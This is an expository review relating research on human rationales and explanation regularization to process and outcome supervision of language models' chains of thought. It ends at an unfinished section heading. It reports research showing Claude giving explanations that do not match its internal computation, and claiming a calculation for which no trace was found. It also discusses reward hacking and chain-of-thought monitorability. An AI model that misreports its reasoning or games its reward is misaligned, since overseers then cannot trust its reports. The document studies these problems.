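# What research on human rationales predicts for supervising a model's chain of thought

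## Rationales, chains of thought and what it means to supervise reasons

Most systems that classify text learn from examples that people have labelled. For instance, someone reads a film review and records that it is negative. After enough of these examples, a program can classify reviews that nobody has read. The label records the reader's verdict but not the reasons for it. Since the mid-2000s, researchers in natural language processing (the part of computer science that deals with human language) have also collected the reasons and trained models on them. They hoped the models would learn from fewer examples and rely on the right evidence.

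Developers of large language models now face a similar choice. These models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can train them on the answer alone or also on judgments of the reasoning. Years of earlier research on human rationales document what happens when training uses more than the answer. How far those findings apply to supervising a model's reasoning depends on what the two practices have in common.

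### One film review and one sum

Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, use the example of a one-line film review labelled "negative". Its writer calls the film "extraordinarily horrendous" and refuses "to waste any more words on it". A rationale is a person's stated reason for that label, given as a highlight or a free-text explanation. A highlight marks the parts of the input that support the label, here perhaps the words "extraordinarily horrendous". A free-text explanation gives the reason in ordinary sentences, for instance that the reviewer thought the film too bad to deserve a longer review.

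Free text can carry more information than a highlight. In another of their examples, one sentence describes a race dog running on a track, the other says that the dog runs around his yard, and the label is "contradiction". A highlight can only mark "track" and "yard", while the written explanation adds the missing fact that people do not usually have a race track in the yard.

Sufficiency is how well a person or model can predict the answer from the rationale alone. "Extraordinarily horrendous" is highly sufficient, since anyone who saw only those two words would guess "negative". But it isn't all the evidence, because a reader could still infer the verdict from the remark about wasting words if those two words were removed. Annotators are typically asked to mark enough evidence and seldom all of it, so an unmarked word may still be a good reason.

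The usual way to train on highlights is explanation regularization, which adds a training penalty when the inputs a model relies on differ from those people marked. Hartmann and Sonntag (2022), in *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations*, write the quantity that training tries to make small as

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{dist}(a_i, \hat{a}_i)$$

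The first term measures the model's errors on the labels. In the sum, $a_i$ is the importance a person gave to word $i$, usually 1 if they highlighted it and 0 otherwise, and $\hat{a}_i$ is an estimate of how much the model relied on that word.

Four more terms concern how researchers check whether any of this helped. An in-distribution test uses data from the same source as the training data, such as more reviews from the same website. An out-of-distribution test uses data from a different source, such as reviews of kitchen appliances. A gain on either test doesn't show what caused it, so some researchers run a random-rationale control, in which they repeat the training with random or irrelevant rationales, such as marking "film" and "any", and see whether the gain remains. Free-text explanations also risk label leakage, where an explanation gives away the label through its wording or form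 rather than its reasoning. If annotators began every explanation of a negative review with "The reviewer complains", a model could predict the label from those three words and ignore the rest.

A language model's chain of thought is the text it writes before its final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Roger, who has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three balls each. Asked how many he has now, a model can answer "11" straight away, or it can first write that Roger started with five balls, that two cans of three make six, and that 5 + 6 = 11.

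Outcome supervision trains on whether the final answer is right. Process supervision trains on judgments of the intermediate reasoning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, defines two rewards, which in simplified notation are

$$R_{\text{outcome}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the final answer is right} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad R_{\text{process}} = s_1 + s_2 + \cdots + s_T$$

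where $T$ is the number of steps and $s_t$ is the score for step $t$, judged in the light of the problem and the steps before it. For Roger's tennis balls the outcome reward is 1 if the answer is 11 and 0 otherwise, whatever came before it. The process reward adds up a separate score for each of the three statements. The scores can come from people or from a process reward model, which is a model trained to score each step of a written solution. Either kind of reward can invite reward hacking, in which a model scores well on the training reward without doing the intended task.

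### Why a reason might teach more than a label

The argument for collecting rationales is that a label doesn't show which features of an example justify it. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, called this problem "credit assignment", because the learning program has to find out which of the many features earned the label. The one-line review has sixteen words and one label. From the label alone, "film" is as likely to be the reason for it as "horrendous", and the program needs many more reviews, good and bad, to rule "film" out. The highlight immediately narrows the sixteen candidates to two.

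More examples do not always solve the problem. Suppose that negative reviews in some collection happened to use "film" more often, and positive ones "movie". More reviews from that collection would not show a model that the choice of word is irrelevant to sentiment. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) describes how models tend to learn shortcuts specific to one dataset, and treats human rationales as extra information that can steer them away from these shortcuts. The same argument therefore supports both the hope that rationales will let models learn from fewer examples and the hope that they will make models rely on the right evidence, though a method could achieve only one of these.

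The argument assumes that the reasons are good. Hartmann and Sonntag pass on a warning that explaining a label takes deeper knowledge than assigning it, so a person who chooses the right label can still explain it wrongly.

Hartmann and Sonntag's survey covers work that uses highlights and free text to improve language-processing models. The motives it lists are using annotators' time more efficiently, doing better on data from new sources, reducing bias, and getting better explanations from the model. It also describes four common ways to train with rationales. One is explanation regularization. In another, a parser turns written explanations into rules that label more examples automatically. Multi-task learning trains a model to produce both the answer and the explanation, with most of its parameters shared between the two tasks. In an explain-and-predict pipeline, one component produces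 an explanation and another answers from that explanation alone. Hartmann and Sonntag found almost no studies comparing these methods, so it is hard to tell whether a given success is due to the rationales or the method.

Wiegreffe and Marasović catalogue 65 datasets of human explanations, sort them into highlights, free text and structured explanations (such as chains of facts), and examine how researchers collected them. They distinguish three uses for the data: as additional supervision for the task, as examples for training models to produce explanations, and as a standard for grading models' explanations.

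### Plausibility and faithfulness

An explanation can convince a reader and still misdescribe how the model reached its answer. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) ask researchers to distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what produced the model's answer.

A model can give an acceptable explanation of an answer that doesn't describe how it reached that answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined Claude's internal computations as it added 36 and 59. It found parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and another working out the last digit exactly, which combined to give 95. When asked how it got 95, Claude describes the school method of carrying the 1. A teacher would accept that explanation, but it doesn't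 match the computation the researchers traced. Anthropic suggests that Claude may have learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide.

Jacovi and Goldberg had made the same point about rationales in general. If developers train a component to write explanations by showing it human ones, the training favors plausibility and doesn't guarantee faithfulness. They argue that more annotation cannot fix this. People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation, and for the same reason they cannot supply faithful explanations as training data. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the risk with a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how the model reached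 it. They also think strict faithfulness is probably unattainable, since every explanation simplifies, and would rather measure faithfulness by degrees.

A human rationale records what a person finds convincing, but training on it can still make a model's stated reasons more faithful if it changes how the model decides, so that the decision depends on those reasons. Explanation regularization attempts this. Training a model to write explanations doesn't necessarily do so, because the explanations can improve while the model makes decisions the same way as before.

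### The analogy with process supervision

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) argue for process supervision on the same ground in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, and use the phrase "credit assignment". A reward model trained only on whether whole solutions are right has to infer where the wrong ones failed. On hard problems most attempts contain an error somewhere, so labeling another one "wrong" adds little information. Labels on each step show how much of the solution was sound and which step introduced the error.

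Their labelling scheme makes the difference exact, because people labelled each solution only up to its first mistake. If a solution is correct, outcome and process supervision both convey that every step is right. If it is wrong, both show that it contains a mistake, and process supervision also shows where the first one is. Similarly, the label on the film review gives the verdict, and the highlight shows which part of the text supports it.

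Lightman and colleagues do not cite the rationale research, and the parallel is an inference from the similarity between the two arguments. But the two lines of research share some vocabulary. Wei and colleagues call written steps "natural language rationales", and Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, use "rationales" for the reasoning that people write out for language models to copy. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) compares training on a chain of thought to watching an expert work, false starts included, and calls it natural to expect faster learning from that than from seeing only the conclusion. The two lines of research also share practices. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, count imitating human-written solution steps as a process-based method, so a collection of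 worked solutions belongs to both.

### Where the analogy is weak

An annotator's highlights mark words in a review without changing it, whereas a chain of thought is new text that the model writes, and its answer may depend on that text. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, trace this dependence to the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading language models. A Transformer passes information upward through a stack of layers, and a result from a late layer can reach an early one only if the model writes it down and reads it again. Any long enough series of dependent steps must therefore pass through the written text, which serves as working memory.

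On easier problems the model may not need the text. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that deleting the chain of thought left most answers unchanged in most of the cases tested. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models often settle on an answer well before they stop writing, and that the later steps don't change it. Anthropic compared Claude's written steps with its internal computation. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, the intermediate step it wrote also appeared in the internal computation. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers could find no trace of one.

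Supervising a chain of thought can therefore change the reasoning, remove working memory that the model was using, or change only the wording. Marking words in a review carries no comparable risk of removing something the model needs. In the rationale research, explain-and-predict pipelines are the most similar to chains of thought, because their answer depends on the explanation by design. Much other work on written explanations is less similar because, as Wei and colleagues note, explanations have typically come after the answer.

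The two fields also train differently. Most rationale research imitates fixed annotations: people write or mark their reasons once, and training pulls the model towards them. Much reasoning training is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and a reward decides which of them to encourage. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one version. For each question the model R1-Zero writes 16 attempts, and each attempt $i$ receives an "advantage" that compares its reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the whole group:

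$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The reward depends on whether the final answer is correct and whether the reasoning appears between set markers, but not on the content of the reasoning. The developers suspected that human reasoning patterns would keep the model from discovering others.

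Flaws in fixed annotations can mislead a model, but training on them doesn't involve a search for those flaws. Reinforcement learning comes close to searching for flaws in the reward, because it reinforces whatever scores well, including attempts that nobody foresaw. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without learned reward models for either answers or steps, because its developers had seen that such models were vulnerable to reward hacking at scale. Korbak and colleagues add that when the reward depends only on outcomes, the only pressure on the chain of thought is to help reach a right answer. They think process supervision, which shapes the text directly, could make the chain of thought less faithful but could also make the reasoning safer.

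The division is not clean. Pang and colleagues describe a widely used recipe that first trains a model to imitate human-written reasoning, then applies reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. Lightman and colleagues used step labels to train a reward model and deliberately did no reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the solutions. Findings about rationales should apply most directly to the imitation stage, and less certainly to any later use of a reward.

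The last weak point is that rationale methods usually reward a model for matching a person's reasons, whereas step scoring often rewards correctness. If an annotator marked only "extraordinarily horrendous", a rationale method would penalise a model for relying on the remark about wasting words, even though that remark is perfectly good evidence. For step scoring, Lightman and colleagues asked labellers to mark a step positive if it was correct, reasonable and made progress, neutral if it was sound but made no progress, and negative otherwise. They withheld reference solutions so as not to bias labellers towards one path. Under these rules, solving Roger's problem as 5 + 3 + 3 would not lower the score.

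Even when annotators judge correctness, though, human habits still have some influence. Uesato and colleagues showed their annotators a reference solution and asked them to find the first major mistake. They discuss a solution about a man who changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings. It multiplies correctly and reaches the right total for two days, 12, but it also says that he "goes out 6 face masks every day". They class the reasoning as incorrect, partly because it fails as ordinary English. A scorer trained on such judgments would favour solutions that read as a person would write them, as well as valid solutions. Korbak and colleagues mention other forms of process supervision that have little to do with validity, such as rewards for shorter reasoning, for a certain style and for the absence of offensive content.

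A step can also be correct without being faithful. Carrying the 1 is a valid way to add 36 and 59, so a labeller checking Claude's account for errors would pass every line, even if Claude did not add the numbers that way.

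## Highlighted evidence as a training constraint

The first experiments with highlights produced large gains from small amounts of training data. Within fifteen years, adding highlights to language model training often brought little or no improvement. This history matters for step-level supervision because the early methods are simple enough to show what a highlight adds to a label, and therefore when it stops adding anything.

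### From a highlight to a constraint

Zaidan and colleagues used a support vector machine that gives every word a weight and classifies a review as positive if the weights of the words that appear in it add up to more than zero. If $\mathbf{x}$ records which words appear and $\mathbf{w}$ holds the weights, the total is $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}$. They trained the model by looking for small weights that give each positive review a total of at least 1 and each negative review a total of −1 or less.

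To use a highlight, the researchers delete the highlighted phrase from a positive review $\mathbf{x}$, which leaves a contrast document $\mathbf{v}$. They then require

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v} \ge \mu$$

where $\mu$ is a margin that they tune. The review must look less positive without the evidence for calling it positive, although it may still come out positive overall. For a negative review the signs flip. A review with eight highlights yields eight contrast documents, each missing one phrase.

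An annotator has highlighted "superb" in the positive review "Thin plot, superb acting". The table compares two candidate sets of weights for a learning program. Both give "plot" a weight of zero.

| | thin | acting | superb | Total for the review | Total without "superb" | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights A | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Weights B | −0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

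The label cannot separate A from B, because both give the review a total of exactly 1. Training an ordinary support vector machine would slightly favor A, because it penalizes large weights, and half the sum of the squared weights is 0.47 for A and 0.54 for B. But A treats "acting" as the reason for the verdict, so it would misclassify the next review that complains about the acting. With $\mu = 0.5$, the highlight favors B, because deleting "superb" lowers B's total by 1.0 and A's by only 0.3.

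Annotators sometimes highlight badly, so the method allows violations at a price. The full problem is to minimize

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2 + C\sum_i \xi_i + C_{\text{contrast}}\sum_{i,j}\xi_{ij}$$

subject to

$$y_i\,\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}_i \ge 1-\xi_i, \qquad y_i\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}_i-\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}_{ij}) \ge \mu(1-\xi_{ij}), \qquad \xi_i,\ \xi_{ij} \ge 0$$

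Here $y_i$ is +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, $\mathbf{v}_{ij}$ is review $i$ without its $j$-th highlight, and each $\xi$ measures how far a requirement falls short. In the example, A has a shortfall of 0.4, because 0.3 = 0.5 × (1 − 0.4). B therefore has the lower objective value once $C_{\text{contrast}}$ exceeds 0.175. Below that value, A remains the solution despite the penalty for its shortfall on the annotator's highlight.

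Subtracting $\mathbf{v}$ from $\mathbf{x}$ leaves only the deleted words. Dividing both sides of the requirement by $\mu$ gives it the same form as the requirement for an ordinary labelled review. Each highlight therefore acts as an extra training document, here the single word "superb" with the label "positive". This document doesn't constrain the weight of "acting", which the program can still learn from other reviews.

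### What the highlights were worth in 2007

One of the researchers highlighted an average of between eight and nine phrases in each of 1,800 film reviews. Models were trained on up to 1,600 of these reviews and tested on 200 others, and the results were averaged over nine runs. With 1,600 training reviews, highlights raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%, which removed about a third of the errors. That is only about seven more correct answers on 200 test reviews, but the improvement was statistically significant at every training size.

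With 800 reviews, half of them highlighted, the classifier reached 89.2% accuracy, compared with 88.5% from 1,600 reviews with labels alone. Most of the benefit came from the first highlights, since highlighting the other 400 reviews added only 0.1 percentage points. With 1,600 reviews, highlighting half gave 91.7%. Randomly discarding some highlights from every review, to imitate a lazy annotator, gave much the same results as highlighting fewer reviews thoroughly.

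Zaidan and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers on altered reviews. Deleting the highlighted phrases from the training text lowered accuracy substantially, so the annotator had marked much of the usable evidence. Keeping only the highlighted phrases lowered it even further, so the unmarked text evidently contained useful evidence too. The contrast method did best because it learned from the whole review and used the highlights as a hint about which text mattered.

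### Modelling the annotator

Deleting a phrase works for text, but a photograph has no neutral color with which to replace a highlighted region. Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, therefore dropped the contrast documents and modelled how a person produces highlights. Leaving out standard penalties on large parameters, their training maximizes

$$\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i) + C\sum_i \log p_\phi(r_i \mid x_i, y_i, \theta)$$

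The first sum is the usual term for the probability of the correct labels given the classifier's word weights $\theta$. The second is the probability that an annotator who judged reviews by those weights would produce the highlights $r_i$. The parameters $\phi$ describe the annotator's habits, such as how long the highlights are and whether they stop at punctuation. If annotators keep highlighting "great" in positive reviews, training can make those highlights more probable by raising the classifier's weight for "great".

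This works only because Zaidan and Eisner let the highlighting model use individual words almost entirely through their weights in the classifier, so fitting the highlights meant changing how the system classified reviews. Otherwise, the highlighting model could have learned that people tend to mark the word "great", which would have improved its predictions of the highlights without changing the classifier.

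The balance between the two sums also mattered. A hundred reviews supply 100 labels but about 74,000 words, each either inside or outside a highlight. When Zaidan and Eisner weighted both kinds of data equally, the model predicted highlights better but classified reviews noticeably worse. They settled on values of $C$ between 1/300 and 1/50. They also found that a highlighting model with 115 features predicted highlights significantly better than one with six, but barely improved classification further.

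With 100 training reviews from each of four annotators, the method raised accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points, from 70–73% to 74–77%. With only 20 reviews, it added 1.4 to 3.2 points, but that was too little data to train a good classifier with or without highlights.

### Highlights in neural networks

Zhang, Marshall and Wallace (2016), in *Rationale-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, brought highlights into neural networks, which build their own features from text instead of giving each word a fixed weight. Their network first learns from the highlights to estimate, for each sentence $j$, the probability $p_j^{\text{pos}}$ that it is a reason for a positive label and the probability $p_j^{\text{neg}}$ that it is a reason for a negative one. It then represents the document as a weighted sum of its sentences:

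$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{doc}} = \sum_{j} \max\left(p_j^{\text{pos}},\, p_j^{\text{neg}}\right)\mathbf{x}_j$$

where $\mathbf{x}_j$ is the list of numbers that represents sentence $j$. A plot summary gets a weight near zero and a sentence of praise gets a weight near one. The network then learns to predict the label from $\mathbf{x}_{\text{doc}}$.

On the film reviews this network reached 90.43%, compared with 87.14% for the same design without highlights and 88.89% for a new implementation of the 2007 method. Zhang and colleagues also built a version that learned its sentence weights from the labels alone. It scored 86.69%, no better than giving every sentence the same weight. This suggests that the highlights helped by identifying the important sentences, since the network could give those sentences more weight but could not learn from the labels which ones they were.

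They also tested four tasks that involve judging from a medical article whether a clinical trial was at risk of bias. The articles have about 300 sentences each, of which fewer than one is highlighted on average. The network scored 2.2 to 6.0 points higher with the highlights than without them. The gain was largest on the task with the fewest articles, 2,706, but the other three tasks showed no consistent relationship between gain and number of articles.

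### Penalizing the wrong evidence

The methods so far push a model towards evidence that people marked. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, push it away from evidence that people rule out. Their form of explanation regularization adds a penalty to the usual label loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda\sum_{n}\sum_{d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat{y}_{nk}\right)^{2}$$

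The derivative, called the input gradient, measures how much the predicted probabilities $\hat{y}_{nk}$ of the possible labels $k$ would change if input $d$ of example $n$ changed slightly. $A_{nd}$ is 1 if that input should be irrelevant and 0 otherwise, so the penalty grows when the model is sensitive to irrelevant inputs. Ross and colleagues chose not to reward sensitivity to relevant inputs, because a model that is confident in its answer may rightly have small gradients everywhere, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be.

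They tested the penalty on images of handwritten digits with a small gray square added in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. The network learned to use the square, scoring 99.6% in training and 55% on the test. Adding a penalty on the square's pixels raised test accuracy to about 96%, the level the same network reached on ordinary digits.

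Ross and colleagues directly measured the reduction in training examples. They made 25-pixel images that a network could classify by either of two rules, one about the four corner pixels and one about three pixels at the top. Without a penalty, the network needed almost 10,000 images to reach 95% accuracy. When the penalty covered every pixel except the corners, it needed fewer than 100. But penalizing only the corners lowered accuracy until the training set was large enough, because this ruled out the rule the network normally learned and left the other 21 pixels open. Ruling out one wrong reason is much less informative than identifying the right one, and it can increase the number of examples needed if the remaining rule is harder to learn.

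These are best cases for the method, because the researchers had planted the decoys themselves and knew exactly which pixels to penalize. Highlights on a film review don't show for certain which words to penalize, because an unmarked word may still be good evidence. Choosing $\lambda$ is also difficult. Developers usually pick such settings by checking accuracy on held-out data, but held-out data from the same source contains the same decoys. Ross and colleagues suggest raising $\lambda$ until the two terms are of similar size, and report that much larger values reduced the model to guessing.

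### What theory says about the saving

Theoretical work explains why, and under what conditions, a few marked words can replace many labels. In *Learning with feature feedback*, Poulis and Dasgupta (2017) study a setting in which every document is a mixture of topics. Some topics indicate a label, such as a topic about legislatures for the label "politics", and others indicate none. With only documents and labels, it is NP-hard even to find an assignment of labels to topics that could have produced the data, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

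If the annotator also picks out a telling word or two in each document, counting is enough. Each picked word is a vote that links its topics to the document's label, and a topic with enough votes takes the label they favor. When the predictive topics are all equally common, the number of labelled documents needed grows in proportion to

$$|P|\,\ln(Tk)$$

where $|P|$ is the number of predictive topics, $T$ the number of all topics and $k$ the number of labels. Irrelevant topics matter only through the logarithm, so adding thousands of them costs little. The result assumes that annotators do not systematically mislead and do not systematically avoid any informative topic.

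For classifiers that weight individual features, such as the support vector machine, Poulis and Dasgupta relax the usual penalty on large weights by a factor $c$ for the features that the annotator picked. The main term in their limit on the gap between training error and true error is then proportional to

$$\lVert \mathbf{w}^*\rVert \cdot \max_{\mathbf{x}}\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{c}\lVert\mathbf{x}_o\rVert^2+\lVert\mathbf{x}_R\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{n}}$$

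where $\mathbf{w}^*$ is the ideal set of weights, $\mathbf{x}_R$ and $\mathbf{x}_o$ are the relevant and irrelevant parts of a document, and $n$ is the number of training documents. Suppose that irrelevant words account for nine tenths of $\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert^2$ in every document, that $\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert^2$ is 1, and that $c$ is 20, the strength used in their experiments. The quantity under the first root falls from 1 to 0.9/20 + 0.1 = 0.145. This term then reaches any given value with about a seventh as many documents.

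The formula holds only if the annotator has picked every feature that the ideal classifier uses. The whole term also shrinks as $n$ grows, with or without feedback, so the advantage of feedback disappears once labels are plentiful. Poulis and Dasgupta simulated the annotator with words known to predict the label and found that the benefits "diminish asymptotically". Feedback that included only moderately predictive words helped while labels were scarce but did slight harm once there were many.

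Other theorists have studied a teacher who gives a reason only when the learner makes a mistake. For example, the learner calls an animal a zebra because it resembles an earlier picture of a zebra, and the teacher replies that it is a horse because it has no stripes. *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues, 2018) showed that, for some classes of problem, the number of mistakes a learner makes with this feedback depends on the complexity of the concept and not on the number of available features, even if that number is infinite. *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2020) extended such results to teachers who sometimes make mistakes.

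Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025) give the most extreme contrast in *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*. They construct a problem on which a learner that receives such reasons makes at most one mistake, while there is no finite limit on the mistakes of a learner that receives only labels. They also show that if the teacher's answers do not always fit the assumed pattern, no general method can guarantee that the learner's rate of mistakes approaches the best achievable, although methods with this guarantee exist for some kinds of teacher.

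### Why the gains shrank

In theory, then, highlights help most when there are few examples and many candidate features, and when the highlights are complete and correct. Pretrained language models changed the first condition. BERT, released in 2018, had already learned from a large body of text before it was trained on a particular task. A support vector machine has to learn from the labeled examples alone that "superb" is praise, whereas BERT's pretraining covered the word in thousands of contexts, so a small number of labels may be enough to connect it with a positive verdict. This explanation is an inference, but it fits what followed.

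Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, observe that attempts to raise the accuracy of such models with human highlights had mostly failed, and examine why. They work with extract-then-predict models, which are explain-and-predict pipelines whose explanation is a highlight. With $g$ for the extractor and $f$ for the predictor:

$$\hat{\boldsymbol{\alpha}} = g(\mathbf{x}), \qquad \hat{y} = f\big(m(\mathbf{x},\hat{\boldsymbol{\alpha}})\big)$$

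The mask $\hat{\boldsymbol{\alpha}}$ has a value near 1 for each chosen word and near 0 for the others, and $m$ replaces the others with a blank symbol. Without highlights, developers train the two parts to answer correctly while choosing as few words as possible. With highlights, they train the mask to match the human one, $\boldsymbol{\alpha}$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \ell(y,\hat{y}) + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\alpha_i,\hat{\alpha}_i)$$

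where $\ell$ is the prediction error and $n$ is now the number of words. The design has an obvious appeal, since the predictor cannot use a word that it never sees, though the two parts can learn to signal the answer to each other through the choice of words.

Before training on highlights, Carton and colleagues tested whether highlights could help at all by giving only the highlighted text to a BERT model trained on full texts. They used three tasks: judging whether an answer to a question about a passage is true (MultiRC), checking claims against Wikipedia (FEVER), and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (e-SNLI). The table gives accuracy in percent.

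| | BERT, full text | Same model, human highlights only | Extract-then-predict, trained on highlights | Best variant trained on highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 68.1 | 73.9 | 67.0 | 71.2 |
| FEVER | 90.2 | 89.4 | 90.7 | 91.5 |
| e-SNLI | 89.7 | 73.9 | 87.8 | 90.1 |

The highlights clearly helped only on MultiRC, where the passages are long, the questions are hard for BERT, and the highlights mark the sentences needed for the answer. The e-SNLI texts average 24 words, and removing most of the words leaves fragments unlike anything in the training data. When Carton and colleagues also trained the model on highlighted fragments, accuracy on e-SNLI rose to nearly 100%, which they attribute to probable label leakage.

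Even on MultiRC, the advantage of human highlights over the full text vanished once Carton and colleagues randomly deleted about 40% of the highlighted words. To improve on the full text, an extractor must therefore recover at least 60% of the highlighted words on MultiRC, and more than 90% on FEVER and e-SNLI. Adding irrelevant words to the MultiRC highlights did much less harm than deleting the same number of highlighted words.

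Some human highlights were themselves harmful. The model answered 26% of the MultiRC examples wrongly when it saw only the human highlight. It would have answered about a quarter of those correctly with the full text, and Carton and colleagues say these highlights "sabotage" the model. Together with the accuracies in the table, these figures imply that human highlights corrected the model's answer in about 13 cases out of 100 and made it wrong in about 7, a net gain of 6 points.

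These measurements explain the disappointing results of plain extract-then-predict training. On MultiRC, the trained extractor recovered only 53% of the highlighted words, below the 60% it needed, and accuracy fell slightly below that of ordinary BERT. Carton and colleagues then changed the training to favor recovering more words, selecting whole sentences, or marking words as important while leaving the rest of the text visible. The best combination recovered 78% of the highlighted words and gained 3 points on MultiRC. The best variant for FEVER gained about 1 point, coming within 0.1 points of its accuracy with the human highlights. The 0.4-point gain on e-SNLI was not statistically significant.

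The best variant for each of the three datasets compromised the method's original purpose. The predictor saw the entire text, with the extracted words only labelled as important, so there was little guarantee that it relied on them. These variants were also the best of 72 trained for MultiRC and FEVER and of 36 for e-SNLI. Selecting them this way somewhat overstates the method's gains, although the MultiRC and FEVER gains remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

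The comparison with 2007 is not entirely fair to highlights, because the tasks changed along with the models. Carton and colleagues point out that all three of their tasks involve checking a statement against a text, while evidence of sentiment is usually scattered through a review. Pretraining probably accounts for much of the decline, but none of these experiments runs old and new models on the same data to isolate its effect.

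### Sufficient highlights and useful ones

If some highlights help and others do harm, it would be useful to know which are which before paying for them. Sufficiency looks like the natural test. For a model $M$, an example $x$ with correct label $j$, and a highlight $r$, *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* defines it as

$$\text{suff}(x) = M(x)_j - M(r)_j$$

which is the probability the model gives to the correct label when it sees the whole text, minus the probability when it sees only the highlight. Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.7 for a whole review and 0.9 for the word "superb" alone. The score is −0.2, and the rest of the review was a distraction. Low scores therefore indicate highly sufficient highlights.

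The study, published in November 2025, compared these scores with the results of training on the highlights. It trained four language models on 14 versions of six datasets, applying explanation regularization to the models' attention, the weights they use to combine information from different words. Average performance improved on 6 of the 14 versions for BERT, 7 for Pythia, 8 for ModernBERT and 6 for GPT-Neo. The total, 27 of 56 cases, is about what chance would produce. Roughly ten of these improvements held up across repeated training runs, half of them for BERT. Even that count is uncertain, because there were only three runs per case.

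Sufficiency did not predict where the highlights would help. Across datasets, the correlation was weak or statistically insignificant for every model. Among individual examples, some models even tended to be right more often on texts whose highlights scored as insufficient. The researchers conclude that the score reflects the surrounding text as much as the highlight. For example, if a model has learned a shortcut from the unmarked words, removing them lowers its confidence and makes a good highlight look insufficient. Consistent with this finding, when Carton and colleagues trained a model only on highlights from which it could already answer correctly, accuracy stayed the same or fell, possibly because the model had less data to learn from.

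More encouragingly, models on a hate speech dataset mostly did better with all the words that any annotator had marked than with only those that every annotator had marked. Like the MultiRC results, this suggests that leaving out evidence hurts more than including some doubtful evidence.

The clearest gain from training with highlighted evidence was in BERT's ability to recognize arguments on topics absent from its training data, which improved by 14%, compared with 1% on familiar topics. Pythia and GPT-Neo did not benefit in either setting.

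Training a model to match human highlights can also succeed with little or no change in accuracy. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) trained part of BERT's attention to match human highlights. The overlap score rose from 0.130 for ordinary BERT to 0.539, while accuracy rose from 69.0% to 69.6%, less than the typical variation between training runs. Highlights are still used with larger models. In *Less Is Moral*, Fu and Rizoiu (2026) included them in training an 8-billion-parameter model to detect moral language, but removing a different component, based on a theory of morality as cooperation, hurt performance on new data the most.

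The four models in the 2025 comparison are small by current standards, with between 110 and 160 million parameters, so the evidence for shrinking gains comes mainly from comparing classifiers without language pretraining to early pretrained models. Applying the trend to models thousands of times larger is an extrapolation.

### Prediction: step labels save examples mainly when labels are scarce

None of these sources contains a conclusion about chains of thought, so the following predictions are inferences. Labels on individual steps should save the most training examples when knowing whether the final answer is right still leaves many possible explanations for the result, as when solutions are long, few attempts are labelled, and the model cannot yet tell sound steps from unsound ones. The advantage over outcome supervision should shrink as labelled outcomes accumulate or the underlying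 model gets better at judging steps. It should also depend on labelling nearly all the sound steps as sound, because missing evidence did more harm than superfluous evidence in the work on highlights.

To test this, researchers would have to compare training on step labels with training on outcomes, using increasing numbers of solutions, and repeat the comparison with weaker and stronger models. If the gap stayed constant or widened, the prediction would be wrong.

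## Written explanations and worked steps as training targets

In early experiments, free-text explanations seldom taught models more than highlights did, even though they can carry more information. Models that learned to explain why one sentence contradicts another got no better at recognizing contradictions, while models that learned from worked arithmetic solutions improved a great deal. Knowing the reason for this difference would help in deciding which chains of thought are worth supervising.

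### Targets, inputs and priors

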